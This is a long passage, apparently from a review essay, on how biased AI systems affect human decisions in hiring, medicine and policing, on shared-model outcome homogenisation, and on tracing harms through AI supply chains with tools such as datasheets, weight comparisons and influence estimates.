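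One possible remedy in the study has weaker support than its abstract suggests. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious links, here between race and social status. According to the abstract, this can increase selection of candidates who defy the stereotype by 13%, but no direct comparison between people who took the test first and people who took it afterwards was statistically significant.

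Other experiments have given mixed results on whether people amplify a model's bias or reduce it, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), participants picked candidates for an occupation from written biographies, with or without help from one of three classifiers. Some classifiers reduced the gender bias in people's final choices and others increased it. A company therefore can't predict how biased its recruiters' decisions will be from the software's bias alone, and would have to test recruiters and software together.

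### Clinicians and emergency calls

Expertise seems to offer less protection than one might hope. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The Hospitalist reports that 226 received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

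Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when shown with an explanation, a picture highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by only about 2 points, a difference that could have been due to chance, even though some of the pictures highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

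The harm from the biased model was larger than the benefit from the good one. The biases concerned features such as age and weight, not race, and the study used written cases instead of live patients. In practice, a doctor can order another test or ask a colleague, but may also have more patients waiting.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly assigned his race and religion. Participants had to send medical help or, if they thought he might turn violent, call the police. Without AI, neither group showed a significant bias. With biased AI recommendations, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high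 for a Black man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high when the call summary described the man as Muslim. The figures for the non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72.

Odds are easy to misread. If clinicians would call the police for 30% of white men, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.54 gives odds of 0.66 for Black men, which means clinicians would call the police for 40% of them, a difference of 10 percentage points.

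Other participants saw the same biased output as a flag for risk of violence rather than as advice to call the police. With flags, no significant disparities remained. The evidence that people rely less on flags is strong. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.8, whereas a biased flag had no detectable effect. The evidence about race is less precise, because the plausible range for the disparity among clinicians who saw biased flags is 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with recommendations. Flags also made good advice less effective, since non-experts hardly responded to flags from the unbiased model either.

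Adam and colleagues created the bias in this experiment by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had published in 2019, on just 2,000 short sentences. This matters for the dispute about research artefacts because a careless deployer could do the same to a model that had been fair on release. Changing the text shown on the screen could then prevent much of the bias from affecting patients.

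AI advice doesn't always create or widen a disparity. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, and answered questions about treatment before and after consulting GPT-4. Their scores rose by about the same amount for both patients, from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. This is reassuring, but the trial tested only one model and one complaint, and the researchers did not deliberately bias the advice. With about 25 physicians per patient, the trial was also too small to detect anything but a large difference.

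### Bias that outlasts the software

People who use a biased AI system may learn its bias and keep it after the deployer switches the system off. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had participants diagnose an imaginary disease from pictures of tissue samples, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those who had used the AI kept making the same errors when they later worked without it.

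Their 2026 experiments repeated the effect and tested ways to prevent it. Participants classified samples of dark and light cells, 60 with the AI and then 25 without it. They knew that the more common colour decided the diagnosis, so the task was easy to do alone. In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another read that it was right 80% of the time. Although these statements are equivalent, the group that read about errors followed fewer bad suggestions and picked up less of the bias. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped.

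The third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that never had an AI. Even on this easy task, people who received both the biased AI and the warning made more mistakes than this group. It made no significant difference whether the AI tended to miss the disease or to report it where it was absent.

None of these errors disadvantaged a social group, and participants had no prior experience with the disease that might have helped them resist the errors. An experienced doctor might learn less from a bad model, but Vicente and Matute cite a case study in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

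In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how a small bias can grow when people learn from a biased model. In one task, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and they answered "sad" slightly too often. A model trained on their answers had a stronger bias towards "sad", and new participants who worked with that model became more biased. Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a published image generator that produces mostly white men when prompted for a financial manager. After seeing its pictures, participants picked a white man more often when asked who in a line of faces was most likely to be a financial manager. A published model can therefore influence how people judge others even when nobody uses it to make a decision, although the experiment didn't measure how long the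 influence lasted or whether it affected anyone's career.

### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

Experiments isolate the effect of a recommendation, but an arrest involves several people, each relying on the one before. Robert Williams's arrest is unusually well documented because Kashmir Hill reported on it in The New York Times in June 2020 and Williams later sued with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

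In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor sent police the camera footage. Police took a picture from the footage to search with, known as the probe image. It was dim and grainy, and showed a man in a baseball cap who was not facing the camera.

In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran the probe image against a collection of about 49 million photographs. Such a search ranks candidates by similarity, so somebody will be near the top even if the culprit is not in the collection. The examiner chose an old driving licence photograph of Williams from the candidates and sent it to Detroit, with a report marked in capital letters as only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest.

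That July, detectives put the licence photograph in a line-up with five others and showed it to an employee of the security contractor, who had watched the footage but had never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. A detective used the match and her choice to apply for a warrant, and a magistrate signed it. According to the ACLU, the application omitted the fact that the witness had not been in the shop.

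Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the picture from the shop, he held it beside his face, and they could see the difference. Prosecutors then dropped the case.

Many choices would have prevented the arrest. The examiner could have rejected the probe image as too poor to search. The detectives could have compared Williams with the footage, as they eventually did in the interview room, or asked where he had been that evening, when he was driving home from work and posted a video from his car. They could have shown the line-up to someone who had been in the shop. The magistrate could have asked who the witness was. Software that ranked Williams lower would also have prevented the arrest, but the police had at least four chances to catch the software's mistake.

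The line-up did the most to turn a weak lead into apparent proof. Suppose that a lead has a 50% chance of being right, and that a witness picks the guilty person from six photographs 80% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the thief than the other five people do, the witness picks that suspect one time in six, and a positive identification raises the chance of guilt to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1/6) = 83%.

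But face recognition finds people who resemble the thief. If an innocent suspect looks so similar that the witness picks them 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 53%, barely more than before the line-up. The witness in this case compared the photographs with the same footage the software had searched, so her choice added very little evidence.

Detroit settled the lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and accepted new rules that bar its officers from arresting anyone on a face recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. These rules govern how police use the output, so they would help even if the software never improved. In February 2023, before the rules existed, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. A match had led them to an old police photograph of her, and this time the victim picked it from the line-up. Nobody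 had described the carjacker as pregnant, so a visit to Woodruff's home before the arrest would probably have ruled her out.

Williams and Woodruff are both Black, and the American tests of 2019 found that many algorithms produced more false matches for Black faces. This makes it plausible that biased software contributed to their arrests, but doesn't prove it in either case, because a blurred picture can produce a wrong match for a person of any race. The Michigan system used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing, and no public account of the Williams case identifies the photographs that either company trained on. No one has traced any wrongful arrest described here to a named research dataset.

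### What British inspectors found

Police in England and Wales follow similar steps. According to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, investigators gather footage from sources such as shop cameras, doorbells and phones, then send a picture to someone trained to search custody photographs with facial recognition software.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that officers had in some cases placed "excessive reliance" on possible matches without enough other checks, according to CaraComp. This is the same failure as in Detroit, and it weakens the Home Office's argument that officers protect the public from the software's bias. The inspectors did not conclude that officers usually do this, and "some cases" could mean a handful or thousands.

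They also found that police do not always record their use of the software. An officer might therefore treat someone as a suspect because of a match and leave no record of it. If the match was wrong, neither the suspect's lawyer nor a researcher could trace the mistake to the software.

Police forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, and each one exposes someone to a risk of false matches that person should no longer face. This risk comes from record-keeping, so a less biased model would reduce it but not remove it.

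### Why a list of cases cannot show a racial effect

By late 2023, journalists and lawyers had identified seven Americans, six of them Black, whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. The technology may well be far more dangerous for Black people, but we can't establish that from these cases alone. To compare the risk across racial groups, we would also need to know how many people or searches in each group could have led to a wrongful arrest.

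The seven known wrongful arrests, six of them of Black people, could reflect equal or very unequal rates of wrongful arrest, depending on how many searches police ran for each group. Suppose the police forces concerned ran 14,000 searches. If 12,000 were for Black suspects, there was one known wrongful arrest for every 2,000 searches in either group, and the software and the officers may have treated everyone alike. If only 7,000 were for Black suspects, the rate was about one in 1,170 for them and one in 7,000 for everyone else, a sixfold difference. Three of the seven cases came from Detroit, where more than three-quarters of the residents are Black, so a high Black share of the searches there would not be surprising.

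Wrongful arrests could also be divided by the number of residents in each group instead of the number of searches. This would show how likely Black and white residents are to be wrongly arrested, including the effect of police searching for Black suspects more often. Dividing by searches removes that effect, so it is suitable for judging the software but not the whole system.

The numerator is uncertain as well. A case becomes known only if the person learns that police used face recognition, can prove their innocence, and finds a lawyer or reporter. People who plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence are unlikely to appear on any list. Publicity may also favour some cases over others. CaraComp has a podcast episode about a grandmother jailed for six months after a wrong match, but someone held overnight and released would probably attract less attention.

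Britain now publishes some of the figures needed to calculate how often police searches lead to wrongful arrests. About 216,000 searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026. If one in 10,000 of these led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about 22 a year, and if one in 1,000 did, about 216. Incomplete records make it hard to tell which rate is closer to the truth, and the published totals do not break the searches down by race.

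Detroit police still wronged Robert Williams, and his treatment would have been just as wrong if every other person on the list were white. The missing denominator matters only for claims about how often this happens and to whom.

### Arrest figures across cities

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by comparing total arrests in places with and without the technology. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, found that American cities whose police used face recognition had higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people, after adjusting for other city characteristics.

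This is an association, and several other factors could explain it. Police departments that buy face recognition are probably larger and better funded than others, with more cameras and more interest in technology. Any of these differences could affect whom they arrest. A city might also adopt the software because of a rise in crime that had already changed its arrest figures. Statistical adjustment can account for such differences only if researchers have measured them well.

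Estimating the largest effect face recognition could have on arrests is a useful check on studies that compare cities. Suppose a city's police make 10,000 arrests of Black people a year, and 200 of these began with a face match. Even if none of the 200 would have happened otherwise, the software raised the total by about 2%. Wrongful arrests would be a small part of that. If a study finds a much larger difference between cities, most of it probably comes from something else.

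Johnson and other colleagues later used a stronger design in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024). They followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and compared changes in cities that adopted facial recognition with changes over the same period in cities that had not. This controls for constant differences between cities, such as a long history of heavy policing. They found that violent crime fell after adoption and that racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not increase.

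The later result deserves more weight, but it doesn't show that face recognition causes no injustice. The comparison would still be misleading if a city bought face recognition in the same year that it hired more detectives. The finding on disparities covers violent offences, but Williams was arrested for shoplifting. Wrongful arrests are such a small share of all arrests that a city could make several every year, all of Black people, without visibly changing its totals. City-wide figures also combine different vendors' software, thresholds and police procedures, so even if they revealed a disparity, they couldn't show whether it began with a biased model.

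## What happens when many deployers share one dataset or model

Most of the tests described so far examine one system at a time. Such a test can show how often one employer's software wrongly rejects applicants, but not whether another employer's software rejects the same people. It may well do so if both employers use software built on the same dataset or pretrained model. An applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if every other firm makes the same mistake.

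### Measuring rejection by everyone

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, named this problem outcome homogenisation and proposed a way to measure it. Suppose that k deployers judge the same people, and let r₁ to rₖ be the shares they reject. Then

homogenisation = (share of people whom all k deployers reject) / (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ).

The product is the share of people they would all reject if their decisions were independent, so independent decisions would give a ratio of 1. A higher ratio means they all reject the same people more often than chance predicts.

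If three firms each independently reject 20% of the same 1,000 applicants, we would expect all three to reject the same 8 people (0.2³, or 0.8%). If all three reject the same 80 people instead, the ratio of actual to expected shared rejections is 10. With identical software, all three would reject the same 200 people, and the ratio would be 25. Each firm rejects 200 people in every case, so an auditor who inspects the firms one by one can't tell these cases apart.

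The ratio can be high without any difference between groups. Suppose half of the applicants are women, each firm rejects 100 women and 100 men, and the 80 people whom all three firms reject are 40 women and 40 men. An audit by gender would find no disparity at any firm or in their combined decisions, but the ratio would still be 10.

A high ratio doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, either. Suppose 10% of applicants lack a licence the job requires, so every firm rightly rejects them, and the firms' other rejections are independent. About 10.1% of applicants are then rejected by all three firms, which gives a ratio of 12.7. Accurate systems should agree about the unlicensed applicants. To find out whether deployers share mistakes, researchers have to count only errors, such as rejections of qualified applicants, which requires knowing who was qualified.

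### Experiments with shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues tested what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, that deployers who share training data or a pretrained model will fail the same people more often. In one experiment, they used US census records to train three models, which predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on three separate samples. They ran similar tests with German loan records and data on American law students.

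Models trained on data from the same people were generally more likely to fail the same individuals as each other, with some exceptions. On the German loan data, models with shared and separate training data had almost identical error rates, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference. On the census data, the ratio was clearly higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1.

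The separate samples came from the same records, so any skew in those records affected both arrangements. The comparison therefore captures only the quirks of a particular sample, and may understate what would happen if firms with unrelated datasets all switched to a single one.

Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained networks to detect earrings and necklaces in celebrity portraits, either from scratch or by adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Contrary to their hypothesis, the networks trained from scratch were the most likely to fail the same people. They suspect that these networks all learned the peculiarities of the portrait dataset because they were trained on nothing else, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others. If so, a shared pretrained model can reduce a problem caused by a shared dataset.

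The method of adaptation also mattered. Retraining only the last layer led to more shared failures than full fine-tuning, both for CLIP and for RoBERTa on four text tasks. This fits the earlier finding that the yellow square's influence was harder to remove when researchers retrained only the last layer. But the number of unchanged weights doesn't reliably predict homogenisation. BitFit, which leaves 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged, produced about as much homogenisation as full fine-tuning.

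### Commercial systems that fail on the same cases

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for shared failures in products already on sale. It used an audit of services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, with three competing services for each of 11 test sets. All the failures were errors, so differences in what people deserved can't explain them. The ratios below are calculated from the published error rates for five of the sets.

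| Test set | Best service's error rate | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| Facial expressions (FER+) | 15.6% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Customer reviews (YELP) | 4.3% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 9 |
| Voice commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

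The ratio for voice commands is very large mainly because accurate services would almost never fail together if their failures were independent. The observed rate of 1% is more informative, because it means that in about half of the cases where the best service failed, trying the other two would not have helped the customer.

Improvements to the services did little for these customers. When one service became more accurate from one year to the next, cases that both rivals had also gotten wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but only about 10% of the errors it corrected. On one test set, Amazon's service corrected 78 errors that all three services had shared and created 78 new ones.

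Services may fail on the same cases because those cases are harder. Toups and colleagues found more shared failures on facial expressions that human annotators disagreed about, but the services also failed together on some pictures that nearly all annotators labelled the same way. Difficulty alone could explain the overall pattern only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. The researchers could not test whether shared data or models were responsible, because the companies disclose too little about how they built the services.

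Human judgement can be homogeneous too. On 656 pictures of skin lesions, two dermatologists tended to be right and wrong on the same pictures even more than two published AI models did. But the models' shared failures varied with skin tone, while the dermatologists' did not differ significantly. For the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors had been independent, and for the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. A second opinion from the other model was therefore least useful for patients with the darkest skin.

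### Common errors in language models

An employer may not avoid the problem by choosing a language model from a different company, because different models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

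Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Accuracy alone would make models agree on right answers, but agreement on wrong answers is harder to explain. Part of it may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

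Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When the firms used a varied mix of models, about 20% got none. If they had all used one model, 75% would have got none, since every firm would have picked the same quarter. Using different models leaves far fewer people without an interview than sharing one model, but still far more than independent choices would. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job.

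### Four million real applications

The best evidence from actual hiring is in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position compares their play with that of the employer's current staff. Applicants the software does not recommend are unlikely to advance, although the researchers could not see employers' final decisions.

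The software turned down 41.8% of applications on average. If its decisions about each person were independent, roughly 3% (0.418⁴) of those who applied for four positions would have received no recommendation, but 10% received none. Among those who applied for exactly ten, 4% received none, compared with a predicted rate of about 0.02%. That 4% is only about 21 of 522 people.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the fictitious applications were meant to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason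 to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and the researchers had no independent measure of it.

It is also unclear which shared component mattered. The software reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application they made for almost a year, even if each employer had its own model. The study involved no published dataset or pretrained model, so it shows what can happen when employers share a vendor, but it does not show that research artefacts have the same effect.

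Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. But if people applied more widely among the kinds of jobs that similar applicants sought, they would need about 25 applications to cut their risk of being rejected everywhere to 0.1%. They would need only 10 if the decisions were independent.

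Combining results across positions can also hide a disparity between groups. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. This satisfies an American guideline under which regulators check whether any group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. But when each position was tested separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

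### How a more accurate tool can make hiring worse

Sharing a hiring tool can hurt employers as well as applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two firms can each have good reason to adopt the same accurate algorithm and still hire worse staff, on average, than if both had used their own less accurate judgement.

A small example shows how. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is any good, and they choose in turn. Each firm's own ranking puts the good applicant first 60% of the time, and second or third 20% of the time each. A shared algorithm does so 70%, 15% and 15% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two, and one of them gets the good applicant 85% of the time. If both use their own rankings, the first firm succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, the second firm takes a fresh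 look at the remaining two and picks the right one 70% of the time, which gives

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%.

Yet each firm improves its own chance of getting the good applicant by switching to the algorithm, whether or not the other firm uses it. If the other firm already does, switching raises that chance from 40.5% to 42.5%.

The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on such losses in another model of a hiring market and concludes that they do not seem to be a serious threat to overall welfare. Kim and colleagues' simulation also gave mixed results. Firms in it hired the best staff when they used the latest models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

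### Is exclusion everywhere a separate wrong?

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrariness in a decision, which is not usually a moral problem by itself, becomes one when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities. The second case includes firms that each train their own model on a shared research dataset.

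In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues drew on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to explain what is wrong with every employer or lender rejecting the same person. Someone who misses one job can still take part in society as an equal, but someone rejected everywhere cannot. The harm therefore grows sharply when a person loses their last option, and adding up individual rejections does not measure it. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) connects this worry to "patterned inequality", in which one disadvantage leads to the next.

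In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) disagree, mainly because the number of jobs is limited. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing changes which ten. A firm whose first choice takes another job moves down its list, so an applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. Sharing also doesn't always make it more likely that a whole group will be excluded. If every available algorithm ranked a group at the bottom, a shared one would certainly exclude that group. But if none did, separate algorithms could still exclude a whole group by chance, while a shared one could not.

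This is a strong reply for a market that fills a fixed number of vacancies. It is less convincing where firms apply a fixed cut-off, as pymetrics does, or where one person's success takes nothing from another. A lender can often make an additional loan, and when every system misses a patient's cancer, no other patient benefits. Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year. They answer that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. That depends on how well the algorithm is built, and they mention the case of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected before learning that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

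They add, in favour of sharing, that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm. This is plausible for a model on its developer's own servers, as when Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people. It is less plausible for a dataset or model that others have downloaded. The face datasets stayed in use after their makers withdrew them, and correcting the originals would not have corrected the copies. Somebody also has to look for the discrimination, and no single employer is responsible for what happens to an applicant at all the others.

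### The weight of a small upstream bias

Suppose that three firms each reject 20% of qualified men and that a bias raises each firm's rejection rate for qualified women from 20% to 22%. If the firms decide independently, all three reject 0.22³, or 1.06%, of the women and 0.8% of the men, a gap of 0.26 percentage points. If they share one model and follow it exactly, all three reject 22% of the women and 20% of the men. That gap is 2 points, more than seven times as large, although an audit of any one firm would show the same 2-point gap in both cases.

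In relative terms, however, the gap is larger when the three firms decide independently. Women are then 33% more likely than men to be rejected by all three, compared with only 10% more likely when the firms share a model. The shared model is still worse for women as a whole, because all three firms reject far more of them. If the firms then fill a fixed number of jobs, some of the rejected applicants will get offers later, and the final gap will depend on how far down their lists the firms go.

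A two-point bias therefore deserves more attention in a model that a whole industry may adopt than in one that a single firm will use. But withholding one language model would do little for the people it wrongly rejects if rival models make mostly the same errors. Correcting training data that several developers share could help those people more, if that data causes the errors the models have in common.

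## Why harms are hard to trace to their source

To find out whether shared data caused an error, someone has to trace the error back from the person harmed to the dataset. At each step, a job applicant who suspects that software led several employers to reject them would need a record that someone else holds, if anyone kept it.

| What the applicant needs to know | Who could know it | Why the trail may end there |
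|---|---|---|
| Whether software affected the decision | The employer | Rejection emails rarely explain |
| What score the software gave | The employer or the vendor | Each may refer the applicant to the other |
| Which version, threshold and prompt produced the score | The employer and the vendor | Settings change, and old ones may leave no record |
| Whether similar people in other groups got better scores | Anyone with many applicants' results | The records may not include race or age |
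| Which pretrained model the vendor started from | The vendor | Vendors treat this as a trade secret |
| What data that model learned from | The model's developer | The developer may not disclose it, or may not know its origin |

Tracing a harm to its source can fail because records are missing about either the system's use or its data. This happens when British police leave a face search unrecorded, and it happened to Gibson and colleagues, whose stroke dataset had no stated origin.

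Even a complete record showing that someone built a product from a particular dataset or model would not be enough to show that the dataset or model caused the product's harms. Steed and colleagues built an occupation classifier from RoBERTa, but a version without RoBERTa's pretraining put female surgeons at much the same disadvantage. Shared mistakes are weaker evidence than such a record. A product may make the same mistakes as a public model because its builders used that model, because both learned from the same web pages, or because the cases are hard.

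### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that when many people contribute to a computer system, it may not be obvious who is to blame for the harm it does. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes four levels at which the problem arises. A company may have nobody responsible for all the decisions about a program. Separate teams write the program's parts and borrow software from outsiders. The program also depends on other programs, and on hardware that may itself be at fault.

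Pretrained models make harms harder to trace, because a company that builds one into its product adds a component that many people have already worked on. Cooper and colleagues think the model's makers may share the blame for a bad use of it if they did not clearly explain what it was for.

They also discuss how statistical error can hide fault. In their example, a system for detecting skin cancer is right 94% of the time, so its developers can describe any mistake as one they expected. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the system examines 10,000 people and is wrong about 15% of the 1,000 with dark skin and 5% of the other 9,000. That makes 150 + 450 = 600 errors, which matches the 6% error rate its developers expected. If the error rate for dark skin had also been 5%, and the better system made no new mistakes, 100 of the 150 dark-skinned patients would have had a correct result.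 But nobody can tell which 100, so each of the 150 can show only a two-in-three chance of having suffered from the disparity, even though the group can prove it exists.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far along a supply chain each participant can see. An employer knows its vendor, and the vendor knows which company supplied its language model, but the employer may know nothing about the people who labelled that company's data. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that most proposed rules assume somebody controls the system's inputs, structure or outputs, but often no single organisation does.

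Instructions can be as hard to see as data. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in the chain can add its own hidden prompt to a language model, often without the others knowing. An employer that tests its own prompt may therefore be testing several prompts together without knowing it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may come from how components interact and first appear when someone uses the finished system. For example, a laboratory that knows about its biased face-matching model and police who know about their low match threshold may both be unaware that the two together produce false matches.

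A public map of the AI industry now exists, but it lacks the detail an injured person would need to trace a harm to its source. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues started with 36 large model developers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The map covers about 9,700 organisations. It can show that a vendor has a partnership with a model developer, but not which version of a model is inside which product. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals and that their coverage is best around the large developers. A small firm that downloaded a university's face dataset without disclosing it would probably not appear.

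### Documents, and what they leave out

Cooper and colleagues call tracing these harms "an addressable technical challenge". Several tools help with parts of it, but they need different kinds of access and support different conclusions.

| Tool | Access required | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or model card | The published document | Descent, if the makers declared it accurately |
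| Comparison of weights | Both models' weights | Descent |
| Comparison with training order | The original developer's training records and the other model's output probabilities | Descent |
| Matching output to training text | The full training text | Resemblance |
| Influence estimate | The weights and the training data | Causation of an output, approximately |
| Comparison of internal activations | The internals of both models | The subject of the fine-tuning data |

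Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer set questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it should not be used for. A year later, Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji, proposed a similar document for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card lists a model's intended uses and its error rates for different groups. Menon and colleagues added a model card to the PULSE paper after the Obama picture.

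Model cards and dataset documentation take little time to read and may warn a developer in time to prevent harm. After a harm has occurred, their value as evidence depends on what the makers of the model or dataset knew and chose to write down. Most models on Hugging Face do not declare their training datasets, and a model card describes only the version its authors tested.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

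When a vendor does not declare its base model, comparing its model's weights with those of other models can reveal it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, relies on the fact that developers set a network's weights at random before training. Renumbering the units in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves what the network computes unchanged. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 5 in one is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 5 in the other than to resemble unit 812. If one model descends from the other, units with the same number usually still match.

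The test measures how similar the two models are as they stand, then renumbers the units of one at random many times and measures again. The probability of so close a match between unrelated models is

p = (1 + number of renumbered copies that match at least as well) / (1 + number of renumbered copies).

Zhu and colleagues test whether two models are related by checking whether they match better than they do when one model's units are renumbered. If none of 999 renumbered copies matches as well as the original, the p-value is 1/1,000. They tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. Another version of the test still works if a vendor has renumbered the units to hide where the model came from.

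Most vendors will not share their models' weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, describes a way to test whether one model was derived from another using only the suspect model's outputs. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training, so a developer who shuffled the training text and recorded the order can check whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the later passages. An unrelated model's probabilities should not follow that order. The method needs the original developer's cooperation and a product that reveals its probabilities, which a hiring tool that returns only a score out of 100 does not do.

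Both methods could settle whether a vendor used a particular model, but not whether that model contributed to an applicant's rejection. Comparing weights also misses a vendor who trained a new model on another model's answers, because the new model starts from its own random weights. It may still have picked up the old model's biases.

### From an output back to the training data

OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and, within seconds, finds long passages in it that also occur word for word in the trillions of words the model was trained on. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as the cause of the answer. A stock phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and a model can learn a stereotype from sentences that share no wording with its answer. In many of the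 cases that matter most, the answer is also too short to contain a long passage. The models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, for example, answered with a single word.

Influence estimates come closer to causation. They approximate what would have happened if one training example had been missing, without the expense of training the model again. Koh and Liang set out the method for modern networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For a training set of n examples, the change in the model's error on some case after removing example z is roughly

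(1/n) × g(case)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

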